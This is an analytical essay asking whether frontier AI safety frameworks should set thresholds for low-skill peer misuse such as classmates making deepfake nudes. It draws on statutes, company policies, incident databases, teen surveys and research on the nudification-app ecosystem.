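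California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework addressing "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

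This bar is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, at 50 people against thousands, but lowering it further would not bring in peer misuse, because ten thousand pupils who each humiliate one classmate produce ten thousand separate incidents. Each pupil also controls the tool throughout. The statute's extortion clause could cover an AI system that extorted money on its own initiative, if the damage was large enough, but it would not apply if blackmailers directed the system to do so, however many victims they had.

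The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers a wider range of harms. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The examples in an appendix include risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

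The Code mentions image abuse as something for developers to consider, but not as a fifth compulsory risk, so a signatory can conclude that the harm doesn't qualify. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a developer could fairly point out that small, old image generators also make fake nudes. OpenAI's Governance Framework, which the company presents as its public summary under the Code, covers only the four compulsory risks. OpenAI may have considered image abuse and decided against including it, but the document contains no such reasoning.

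If a signatory did identify image abuse as a systemic risk, the Code would require it to define measurable tiers for that risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The obvious capability tier, being able to make the pictures, would not meet that requirement because image generators passed it years ago. But the Code lets developers define tiers partly by a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) and by estimates of risk, so a tier might describe how often a product complies with an unskilled user's requests.

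Both sets of rules also apply only to models above legal thresholds of computing power, and a nudification app may run on a much smaller model. Adding NCII to every frontier framework would bind the companies that make the most capable products but would not cover many of the worst products.

Premise 1 is too broad, because developers do think about people without expertise and a framework is only one part of a company's safety work. The documents support a narrower version: *frontier safety frameworks cover unskilled people mainly as possible weapon makers or large-scale attackers, and none of the twelve that METR compared appears to set a threshold for low-skill peer misuse.* This version is limited to thresholds, rather than any mention of such misuse, because Cohere has an entry on child sexual exploitation.

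### Reasons for a high bar

Developers have good reasons for limiting which risks their frameworks cover. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the fullest account of them. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It argues that frameworks are most useful for risks that meet four conditions: a frontier model adds something that existing tools don't, the harm could be severe on a large scale, there is a credible path to extreme harm, and the harm could happen too quickly or be too permanent for anyone to correct.

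Companies usually make a product safer by releasing it, seeing how people abuse it, and fixing it. A developer can treat image abuse this way because next month's filter can still protect other pupils, although the first victims will already have suffered terrible harm. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, a later fix may come too late, so only safeguards in place before release count. A company will not build expensive safeguards against something that has never happened unless a rule forces it to. Frontier safety frameworks supply that rule in "if-then" form: if a model has a certain capability, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before releasing it.

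An if-then rule is a poor fit for a harm that is already happening. Any decent image generator can make fake nudes, so a capability threshold for them would either block all such generators or have no effect.

A disaster that kills a million people in a few weeks would also do more damage than a million separate deaths, because it would overwhelm hospitals, break supply chains and perhaps bring down governments. Public authorities also treat large-scale harms as a separate category. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites, reserves the word "catastrophic" for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds, but this doesn't mean the government is indifferent to smaller harms such as burglary.

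Few people can judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen is good enough to be dangerous, and senior managers can give real attention to only a few reasons for stopping a launch, so a framework with forty categories might become a formality. More thresholds would also create more occasions for wishful thinking about whether a model has crossed one. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

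OpenAI writes in the footnote that sets its severity bar that its "safety stack" covers a broad range of risks, many of them below the bar. It adds that the high bar ensures that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its other publications are consistent with this approach. OpenAI (2026) puts "deepfakes and content provenance" in a different part of its public policy agenda from frontier model safety, and OpenAI's *Safety* page lists new protections for teenagers among its October announcements. The Forum likewise says that many developers have broader policies alongside their frameworks.

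### What a missing threshold costs

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still find it odd that the better-documented harm has the weaker procedure. Developers have to guess at the likelihood of the catastrophes in the frameworks, such as an engineered pandemic, from expert opinion and laboratory proxies. Image abuse is already happening, so they can study actual cases to learn how the product failed. The harm may also seem irreversible to a victim even if the company can repair its filter. The girls in Lancaster spoke of pictures that might resurface for the rest of their lives.

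Testing for biological risks and testing for peer misuse need different people, so the objection about scarce evaluators is weaker than it sounds. The first needs virologists. Testing whether an image editor will undress a stranger takes child-safety specialists, lawyers and patient testers who can write prompts the way teenagers do. The lawyers are needed because testers can't lawfully make CSAM to see whether a filter works. The two kinds of work do compete for money, computing power and the attention of whoever decides on a launch.

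That decision gives the critics their strongest argument. A threshold can give a company a published reason to delay a product, which a usage policy or a better filter does not necessarily do. In August 2026 OpenAI began to suspect that Astra met its "critical" level for cybersecurity, and it tightened the monitoring and security around the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that the model did meet that level and had delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI also reported that, in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

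Outsiders could follow that process because the company had written down in advance what "critical" meant. They could disagree with the decision to release Astra, but they knew what OpenAI had promised. For image abuse, the frameworks don't set a score that a new image editor has to reach or state what happens if it falls short. A company may have such a rule internally, but unless it publishes the rule, outsiders can't tell whether it exists or whether a manager waived it to meet a deadline.

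Publishing a threshold also doesn't guarantee that a company will stop when it reaches it. Anthropic's rewritten policy dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company determined in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Under the policy, reaching that threshold commits Anthropic to pursue goals on its safety roadmap but doesn't require it to stop.

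*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that later that month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep pace. The policy does not seem to have required the pause. This suggests that a company can act without a binding threshold when its leaders already worry about a danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, cites cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control to explain why it matters how companies build AI, but does not mention peer misuse among these dangers.

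The critics could ask for an "acceptable deployment threshold" instead of another capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the two, using deployment thresholds to determine whether a model that already has a dangerous ability is safe enough to release with its safeguards in place. A deployment threshold based on ease of misuse would suit image abuse much better. It also would not have to block every image generator, as some fear a threshold would, although a company would still have to decide how difficult misuse must be before it releases a model.

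### Weighing frequent harms against catastrophes

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the size of the disaster:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths a year.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that one problem kills nobody in almost every year but very rarely kills a million people, while AI-made image abuse has a million victims a year. Which problem is bigger?

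The harm from 100 expected deaths equals the harm to a million victims of image abuse if the average victim suffers one ten-thousandth of the harm of a death. Assuming a death takes away 40 years of healthy life, or about 14,600 days, that fraction is roughly a day and a half. Image abuse is then the greater harm if the average victim would give up more than a day and a half of healthy life to have avoided it. Many of the girls who spoke in court in Lancaster would surely give up more, though a victim who never learns of the picture might not.

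The answer is very sensitive to the probability:

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths a year | Loss per victim at which the two harms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | About 146 days of healthy life |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About a day and a half |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | About 21 minutes |

If the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1 in 100, image abuse ranks higher only if the average victim loses the equivalent of nearly five months. Almost any distress is enough if the chance is 1 in a million. Informed people's estimates of this chance vary at least as widely as those in the table, so two of them could agree on how much victims suffer and still rank the problems in opposite orders.

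The weights are also open to dispute. Some philosophers argue that small harms to many people, such as headaches, can never add up to something as bad as one death. But a sexual fake passed around a school is much worse than a headache, and a few such cases may end in suicide. If that happened to one victim in 10,000, deaths from image abuse alone would equal the 100 in the example. On the other side, some people fear that AI could do worse than kill a million people and could end human civilisation. If they count the generations that would then never live, even a tiny probability of that outcome can outweigh almost any present harm.

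Besides the totals, a developer needs to know where its next month of work would do the most good. Suppose a month spent on weapons safeguards would cut the yearly risk of disaster by a tenth, saving 10 expected deaths a year, while a month spent on image filters would spare 1% of victims, or 10,000 people. The filters would then spare 1,000 victims for each expected death the safeguards prevent, and would do more good only if each of those victims would have lost more than about 15 days. If the filters spared 10% of victims, that figure would fall back to a day and a half. But if most offenders simply moved to another app, the filters might spare hardly anyone.

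Such calculations are an argument against a severity threshold that gives image abuse no weight, however many victims there are. They don't show that fake nudes and pandemics should be covered in the same document, or that a developer should move any biologists to other work. A frontier developer probably has enough revenue to fund both the month of work on weapons and the month on filters. It could also publish a release threshold for image abuse in a separate policy and assign separate staff to it.

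## What incident databases and surveys show

The argument's second premise is that low-skill peer misuse is a large part of the harm AI misuse has already done. Incident databases, which are public collections of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, cover every kind of misuse but include only reported cases. Surveys can reach victims who never told a teacher or the police, but most surveys on this subject ask teenagers about fake nudes, so they provide little information about faked recordings or about misuse among colleagues or former partners.

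### How three databases collect cases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, which is modeled on similar databases in aviation and computer security. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors combine reports about the same event into a single numbered incident, according to Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026). Incident numbers had passed 1,800 by mid-November 2026.

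The AI Incident Database lists incidents involving driverless cars, chatbots and deepfakes together, which makes trends hard to see. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, and his colleagues released the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* to sort them. It uses a language model to classify each incident by type of risk, based on the reports about it, and to record details such as whether the harm was intentional and how severe it was. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the model's classifications match a consensus of human experts about as often as two experts match each other. But the tracker covers the same cases as the database, so it has the same gaps, and finding a lot of fraud in both is only one piece of evidence.

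The OECD's monitor, the source of the Taichung and Đồng Nai cases, relies much more on automation. Software collects news articles through a service called Event Registry, and AI writes the explanation of why each event counts as harmful. In September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, nearly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. That total includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, so it doesn't mean the OECD has found ten times as much harm. One entry from that month, for example, concerns a warning by China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats.

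### Fraud and sexual imagery in the current figures

Malicious use is the largest type of risk in the MIT tracker, ahead of failures and limitations of AI systems. An earlier version of the page attributed 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, to malicious actors. Of the 426 malicious incidents, 329 (77%) fell under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". MIT's classification also puts blackmail and humiliating or sexual imagery under that heading, so the 77% can include fake nudes of classmates as well as fake investment advertisements.

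The quarterly round-ups by Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, separate the two. The table combines some of his smaller groups.

| Incidents added to the database | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 16 | 25 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse and intimate images | 11 | 12 |
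| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Everything else | 36 | 61 |
| **Total** | **109** | **148** |

Over the six months, sexual abuse and intimate images made up 23 of 257 new incidents, or 9%, and scams made up 19%. These shares depend heavily on what the editors were looking for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns readers not to treat his groups as measures of how often each harm occurs. For example, after reports of faked media around an election in Kosovo, he searched the local press for earlier cases, which helps explain why the political group grew so much between May and July. A similar search of local papers for school cases would presumably have produced a similar jump.

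Only some of the 12 sexual cases from May to July are peer misuse. In one, a pupil in Texas reportedly posted a fake nude of a classmate on Snapchat. In another, pupils in Tasmania reportedly made pornographic images of female classmates. In a third, a court reportedly convicted a man in Egypt of blackmailing a relative with fabricated sexual content. A fourth concerns fake images of students at an Illinois high school. But the 12 also include the cases of a New Jersey man who allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography, and of social network users who asked the network's chatbot to uncover the faces of women and children in the Epstein files.

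The previous quarter's cases are similarly mixed. In one, a former teacher in New Orleans allegedly made fake nudes of girls, some of them students, from their social media photos. In another, a man in Kansas was extorted with fake nude images. Atherton's round-up for that quarter also includes an apparent case of peer misuse that is easy to miss because it involves no sexual imagery. A Florida woman reportedly went to jail after her former boyfriend submitted an AI-made screenshot of a text message as evidence that she had violated her bond conditions. Atherton discusses this case among failures of legal and official records, along with lawyers who cited nonexistent court cases.

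School cases were more prominent in the round-up for November 2025 to January 2026. Of 108 new incidents, Atherton lists seven that centred on schools and involved minors. Another concerned a Glasgow man who allegedly made and shared fake nudes of a former classmate. Those eight were about 7% of the quarter's additions, compared with about 3% for the four clearest cases from May to July. Reading every case file carefully would probably raise both figures, since headlines often leave out how the people involved knew each other. Peer misuse would overtake fraud only if that reading found a great many more cases.

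### Mostly low-skill, but seldom among peers

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers an earlier period in more detail. The team, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, collected 191 cases of misuse from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They found the reports through a manual search and with software that scans social media, blogs and news sites. Two researchers independently read each report, recorded the tactics and, where they could, inferred the person's goal. Much has changed since then, so the study is now mainly useful as a picture of the first year or so after generative AI became popular.

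Nearly nine in ten cases exploited things the AI systems were built to do, such as imitating a voice or producing a realistic picture. The rest were attacks on the systems themselves, such as tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. Almost all of these attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and the team found only two real ones. The team concluded that most misuse relied on easily accessible capabilities that require minimal technical expertise.

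The goals were much less favourable to the critics' argument. One case could involve several tactics, so the researchers counted each pairing of a tactic with a goal, 249 in all:

| Goal | Pairings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing public opinion | 66 | 27% |
| Making money from products or services | 51 | 20% |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18% |
| Research and testing | 37 | 15% |
| Harassment | 16 | 6% |
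| Other or unclear | 34 | 14% |

Leaving out the research demonstrations raises harassment's share only to about 8%. These few cases are much like Lancaster. Twelve of the 16 pairings involved sexual images of adults or minors, all of them female. Marchal and colleagues describe fake nudes of high-school students, made for bullying campaigns, as a prevalent trend. They also found voice clones of school principals. But journalists and celebrities were common targets too, so even the 6% includes many cases in which the offender had probably never met the victim.

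The record therefore supports the claim that AI misuse is *mostly low-skill* much better than the claim that it is *mostly among peers*. Critics can easily mistake one claim for the other, because the school cases are examples of both. A typical scam in the databases uses a fake video of a politician or a doctor to sell a worthless investment or cream to strangers. Some scammers exploit a close relationship by cloning the voice of the victim's daughter and pretending she has been kidnapped, but they are still strangers to the victim.

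Even the description "mostly low-skill" needs care, because making the fake may be the easiest part of a crime. One scam network in Atherton's list reportedly hid its activity across 15,500 web domains, which surely took more skill than producing its advertisements.

The 6% share for harassment may also be too low. Non-consensual sexual images of adults appeared in 11 pairings with profit and only 8 with harassment, partly because the researchers counted paid "undressing" services under profit. The seller wants money, but a customer may want to humiliate a classmate. If a newspaper writes about the service, the data omit the customer's motive. Moving all 11 pairings to harassment would bring its share to 11%, still well behind scams.

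### One school, 59 victims, 350 images

The databases depend on press coverage. Atherton told Booth that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents, that not all of their stories reach the database, and that some of the growth in recorded incidents comes from greater media interest in AI. Marchal and colleagues also note that cases with less noticeable harm may get less coverage.

Reporters also have more trouble covering school cases than scams. Many juvenile courts sit in private, schools have to protect pupils' privacy, and families often want no publicity. If the Lancaster judge had not opened his final hearing, much of what the girls said there might never have appeared in print. Fraud victims may be embarrassed too, but the celebrities and doctors shown in fake advertisements have good reason to warn the public. Slovenia's medical chamber issued such a warning in November 2026,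 when a fake video showed one of its surgeons promoting a bogus cure for parasites.

Language also affects which cases get recorded. Atherton has searched for cases in south-eastern Europe because English-language news had missed them. A school scandal covered only by a small-town paper in Albania or Indonesia could easily go unrecorded.

Incident counts also don't reflect the number of victims. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for sexual images of at least 400 minors at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico, which someone reportedly made and sold online. An entry in the OECD monitor covers a face-search company's exposure of more than 9 million facial images. Each counts as one incident, as does a fake video that cheats one person out of $200.

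The Lancaster case shows how much the choice of unit matters. In a hypothetical database of this case and nine scams that each used one fake video to cheat one person, the Lancaster case would be one incident in ten, regardless of how many people it harmed.

| What is counted | Lancaster | The nine scams | Lancaster's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Victims | 59 | 9 | 87% |
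| Fake images or videos | about 350 | 9 | about 97% |

Peer misuse accounts for 87% of the victims in this database and 10% of the incidents, so a critic of AI companies could truthfully cite the first figure and a company the second. But counting victims doesn't always favour the critic. The real database includes an entry on deepfake investment advertisements that reportedly defrauded 5,000 people in Sweden. If that scam were added to the ten cases here, Lancaster's share of victims would drop from 87% to about 1%, while its share of incidents would barely change.

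The databases also make it hard to pick out low-skill peer misuse. The MIT tracker lets users filter incidents by type of risk, intent, timing, severity and the purpose of the AI system, but it does not appear to have a field for the offender's skill or relationship to the victim. Anyone who wanted those facts would have to read the articles behind each incident, which often omit them. Many articles also don't identify the AI tool used. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, which makes it hard to tell how much of the harm frontier companies could have prevented.

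### What teenagers report

Thorn, an American non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, has run the most useful series of surveys. Its *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 online in November and December 2025. Only the 657 respondents aged 13 to 17 were asked about deepfake nudes, which the questionnaire defined as realistic-looking nude photos or videos of a real person made with technology.

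When Thorn asked respondents whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of them, 4% said yes. When asked whether they had ever done this to someone else, 2% said yes. Another 7% had seen a deepfake nude of another child or teenager, and 13% weren't sure whether they had, which may be because a good fake looks like a real photograph.

An earlier survey, Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), covered 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in September and October 2024. Among the teenagers, 6% said they had been victims. Of the whole sample, 13% said they personally knew someone who had been targeted while under 18, and 7% said they personally knew someone who, while under 18, had made a deepfake nude of another minor.

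Outside the United States, the largest study is Disrupting Harm, a joint project of the UN children's agency UNICEF, the international police organisation INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network against child sexual exploitation. UN News' *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse,’ UNICEF warns* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. According to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’*, this figure is an estimate from nationally representative household surveys of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country. UNICEF USA adds that the rate was as high as 1 in 25 in some countries, so the average across all 11 is lower.

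The results are easier to compare if knowing of a case, being a victim and making an image are kept apart:

| Survey | Knows of a case | Was a victim | Made one |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, aged 9–17, 2023 | 11% believed that friends or classmates had made one | – | – |
| US, autumn 2024 | 13% knew someone targeted (ages 13–20) | 6% (ages 13–17) | 2% (ages 13–20) |
| US, aged 13–17, late 2025 | – | 4% | 2% |
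| 11 countries, aged 12–17 | – | 1 in 25 in some countries, in the past year | – |

The "knows of a case" figures are the most likely to mislead, because many respondents can know of the same case. If one girl in a school of 1,000 is a victim and 100 other pupils know her, a survey of the school would find that 10% know a victim, although only 0.1% are victims. Similarly, if a year group hears that one boy has made fake nudes, a hundred pupils can truthfully report that a classmate has done it. Rumour would push the number up further. That may be why 11% of minors suspected their friends or classmates in 2023, while only 2% of young people admitted in later surveys to having made a fake.

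Survey questions can also be too broad. Quinn's *Teens Now Fear Deepfakes More Than Real Nudes* reports that the charity Internet Matters found 13% of teenagers in Britain had had an "experience" with a nude deepfake. That could mean using a nudification app, knowing someone who had used one, or coming across a fake nude online. The figure therefore doesn't separate teenagers who made fake nudes of classmates from those who only saw one of a stranger.

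### How far to trust the 4%

If 4% of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17 have been victims, that is about 840,000 people. The Pulitzer Center has counted a little over 600 students and teachers worldwide who were targeted with deepfake nudes in known cases. Even if the survey overstated the rate tenfold, there would be about 84,000 victims in this age group in the United States alone, so the known cases are almost certainly a tiny fraction of the total.

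Surveys are unreliable when they measure something rare. If only 2% of teenagers have been victims, and 2% of the rest tick "yes" as a joke or by mistake, the survey will show about 4%, twice the true figure. Thorn checked for bots and inattentive respondents, but it can't detect every teenager who answers falsely as a joke. It also recruited from panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, rather than from a random sample, and then weighted the answers to match the census.

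Other errors go in the opposite direction. Victims can't report a fake they don't know about, and a pupil may keep one on his phone for years without showing the victim. Thorn recruited minors through their parents, and it suspects that children from less supportive homes are less likely to take part. Shame also discourages honest answers, especially about having made an image. So the true victim rate could be higher or lower than 4%, while the true rate of making such images is probably above 2%.

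The share of American teenagers who have been victims seems to have fallen from 6% in 2024 to 4% in 2025, even though the tools were getting better and more common. With samples of about 700, the difference could be due to chance. The two questionnaires also differed in content, which can affect how people answer, so the surveys don't establish whether the share rose or fell. Thorn builds technology to fight the problem, which might give it an interest in finding that the problem is growing, but it published the lower figure.

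The survey figures for boys and girls are nearly the opposite of what press reports suggest. In the 2025 survey, 5% of teenage boys and 2% of teenage girls said they had been victims, while 3% of girls and 1% of boys said they had made a fake of someone else. The gap in victims is probably not due to chance, because Gallagher (2025), in *Deepfake Nudes*, notes that boys also reported more victimisation than girls in Thorn's 2024 survey, at 1 in 10.

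One possible explanation is that criminals use fake nudes to extort money from boys, who then don't tell anyone, but in the 2025 survey the same share of boys and girls (6%) had faced sexual extortion. Boys may also be more inclined to give joke answers, or newspapers may find stories about girls easier to sell. Until someone finds out which explanation is right, the surveys are weak evidence about who does this to whom.

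The surveys also give little information about the relationship between maker and victim. According to Gallagher, victims in the 2024 survey said that the images came either from peers or from internet users they didn't know personally. The second group falls outside low-skill peer misuse, so the 4% and 6% are upper limits on peer victims among those who gave true answers. In principle, the 2% of teenagers who admit to making fakes could account for all the victims if each had targeted two different teenagers. This is plausible, since two boys in Lancaster had 59 victims between them. But some of the 2% may not have targeted peers, because a teenager who made a fake nude of a pop star would also answer "yes" to Thorn's question.

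Schools could fill some of these gaps by keeping records of the cases they deal with, if their staff can recognise them. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reports EdWeek Research Center survey data showing that many educators know little about the risk of deepfakes. A teacher who mistakes a fake for a real nude will probably record it as "sexting" and may punish the girl in the picture.

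### What is known about the effects on victims

In Thorn's 2024 survey of young people, 84% said deepfake nudes harm the person in the picture, 7% said it depends, and 9% said they do no harm. When those who saw harm explained it in their own words, 31% mentioned emotional or psychological effects, 30% mentioned damage to the victim's reputation, and 25% said people believe the pictures are real. About 5% mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Over half of the British teenagers in the Internet Matters study thought a fake nude of them would be worse than a real one.

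These survey answers are opinions about harm, mostly from people it has never happened to. They show that the average teenager would dread it, but not how long the distress lasts or how often it leads to missed school or depression.

Those who saw no harm most often said it was because the images are fake. A 16-year-old girl argued that the panic goes away as soon as everyone knows it is a deepfake, because it isn't really the victim's body. Proving that a picture is fake may well help a girl whose classmates believed it was real, but everyone in the Lancaster courtroom knew the pictures were fake, and the girls were still in distress. Part of the injury seems to be that someone they knew made the pictures and that others looked at them.

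Many victims also do not tell their parents. In the 2024 survey, 62% of young people who had not been victims said they would tell a parent if it happened to them, but only 34% of actual victims had done so, according to Thorn's *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025). The 34% is approximate because the sample included few victims. The gap is large enough to suggest that shame or fear stops many victims from asking for help, and their silence is another reason so few cases reach the police or the press.

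The worst outcome is suicide. The AI Incident Database has an entry on a teenager in Laredo, Texas, who died by suicide in June 2026. An AI-generated video allegedly contributed to the death. A single allegation can't establish how often this happens, and suicides usually have several causes.

Better evidence would come from following victims over time and comparing them with similar teenagers who had not been victims. Comparing victims with everyone else would be misleading, because the same teenagers often have other bad experiences online. In the 2025 survey, 67% of those who had made or shared deepfake nudes or faced sexual extortion had also had what Thorn calls an online sexual interaction, such as receiving sexual messages or requests for nudes. If a stranger pesters a girl for pictures, a classmate then makes a fake nude of her, and she becomes depressed, it is hard to tell how much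 of her depression is due to the fake.

The comparison between image abuse and catastrophes depends on how much healthy life the average victim would give up to have avoided the abuse. None of these surveys measured this, so nobody can say whether the average is nearer to a week or a year.

### What share of AI harm this could be

To find the share of AI harm that comes from low-skill peer misuse, one would multiply its number of victims by the average harm to each, and divide the result by the same sum for every kind of AI misuse:

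share = (peer victims × average harm per peer victim) ÷ total harm from all AI misuse.

There is a rough upper estimate of the number of peer victims among American teenagers, but almost no data on adults. The average harm is unknown. The total across all kinds of AI misuse is even harder to estimate, because nobody has surveyed the public about every kind with comparable questions.

The harms also come in different units. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that used voice-changing software and allegedly took about $28 million from more than 20,000 victims, an average of at most about $1,400 each. Whether losing $1,400 to someone who pretended to love you is worse than having a fake nude passed around your school depends on your values, so anyone who adds the two harms together has to judge how they compare.

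Scams are about twice as common as sexual imagery among recent additions to the AI Incident Database. Identifiable peer cases are a small minority, though the database probably misses far more of them than it contains. Fake nudes have affected roughly one in 25 American teenagers, though that estimate is very uncertain, and an unknown share of the images came from people the victims knew. These figures are enough to show that the school cases aren't freak events, but they don't establish that peer misuse is a large part of all harm from AI misuse, so premise 2 remains unproven as stated.

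Researchers could narrow the gap fairly easily. The databases could add fields for the number of victims, the offender's relationship to them and the tool used. Surveys could ask victims who made the image, and ask makers whose picture they used. They could also ask adults the same questions, because too little is known about adults to say whether the typical victim is a pupil, a colleague or a former wife.

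Critics may not need such a strong premise. A developer deciding whether to test its image editor for peer misuse needs to know how many people the harm affects and whether the product contributes to it. If 84,000 American teenagers are victims, the case for testing is the same whether AI-assisted fraud has ten thousand victims or ten million.

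## How consumer apps removed the need for skill

Making a fake nude has become much easier since 2017, because work that users once did themselves now happens inside the product.

| Tool | What the user had to know | What the user had to supply | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swap software (from 2017) | How to install and train a model and correct its mistakes | Many pictures of the target, and a picture or video to put the face into | Many hours, or about $87.50 for a video from a specialist |
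| Fine-tuned image models (from 2022) | How to run an image model and adapt it to one person | About 20 pictures | A powerful home computer |
| Nudification websites (a large business by 2023) | How to upload a file | One picture | 6 cents to $1 an image |
| A chatbot inside a social network (December 2025) | How to reply to a post | Nothing, if the target had posted a picture | Nothing at first |

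### From many pictures to one

In December 2017, Reddit users used a face-swap model to make dozens of fake nudes of famous women. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) trace the technology from then to the present in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. Early face-swap software took a lot of expertise and gave uneven results. The user had to install it, collect many pictures of the target, train a model on them and throw out the failures. Celebrities were the easiest targets because so many clear pictures of them were public.

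People who lacked the skill to do this work could pay someone else to do it. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) cites an average price of $87.50 for a commissioned video on a forum that has since closed.

The next generation of image models needed much less training from users because developers had already trained them on huge collections of captioned pictures from the internet. The models could already draw a realistic human body, so the user only had to add one person's appearance through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. The most popular method leaves the original model unchanged and produces a small add-on file that other people can download.

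In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 model variants that their makers had labelled as depicting a celebrity, all on one public repository. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times in about two years. Of the 2,083 variants of real people that the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women. The researchers generated no images and relied on labels and descriptions, so they can't say how many downloads led to a sexual fake.

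According to the descriptions and tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues read, a maker needed as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes, though some of the most popular variants used around 200 pictures. The 15 minutes presumably excludes time spent learning the software. Hawkins and colleagues also call the necessary hardware consumer-grade, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes the same amount of graphics memory as out of reach for many users.

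Sharing let many people benefit from one person's skill. The variants were downloaded about 430 times each on average, and all of them came from only 2,804 people, one of whom uploaded 975. But this mainly helped people who wanted pictures of someone well known. A pupil couldn't download a model of a classmate, so he would have had to collect the 20 pictures and do the training himself.

Nudification websites also spare users the technical work, because the operator has already chosen a model, put it on a server and turned the usual instructions into buttons. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 of these sites in mid-2024, going through each as a new visitor would. A user uploads one photograph, clicks a button and gets a picture, in some cases about 15 seconds later. One photograph is enough because the software keeps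 the face and background and invents a body to replace the clothes. On nine of the sites, users could also place the person in a sexual scene.

The researchers bought nothing and made no images, so they describe only what the sites advertised. Some sites may have worked less well than advertised.

The cheapest site charged 6 cents an image. The paper gives an average of 31 cents at each site's lowest paid tier, while the researchers' later article gives an average of 64 cents. The article compares its figure with the $87.50 price of a commissioned video, but a video takes more work than a still picture. A fairer comparison is with the one site of the 20 that had a human expert make the picture, which charged $20, about 65 times the 31-cent average.

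Building a nudification site still takes skill, but a few skilled people can supply many unskilled ones. One site claimed more than 100,000 users a day. Five of the sites also sold access to their models, which a customer could use to open a new site without knowing how to train a model.

One-click apps are older than this sequence suggests. Ding and colleagues describe an undressing app from 2019 that had over 95,000 active users. It couldn't produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. Puri (2026) notes in *Small models, big threats* that the app was a variant of a lightweight model that ran on accessible hardware. Since then, the images have become more convincing and the number of sites has grown.

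Some operators openly advertise to people who know their targets. One site in the Gibson study invited visitors too shy to talk to the person they love to upload her photo instead. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found sites that advertised undressing ex-girlfriends (*Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem*, 2026).

### The supply chain behind the button

A nudification site depends on many other businesses. Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources to map 11 kinds of technology, which they group into five roles.

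| Role | Technologies | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, interfaces | Produce the picture |
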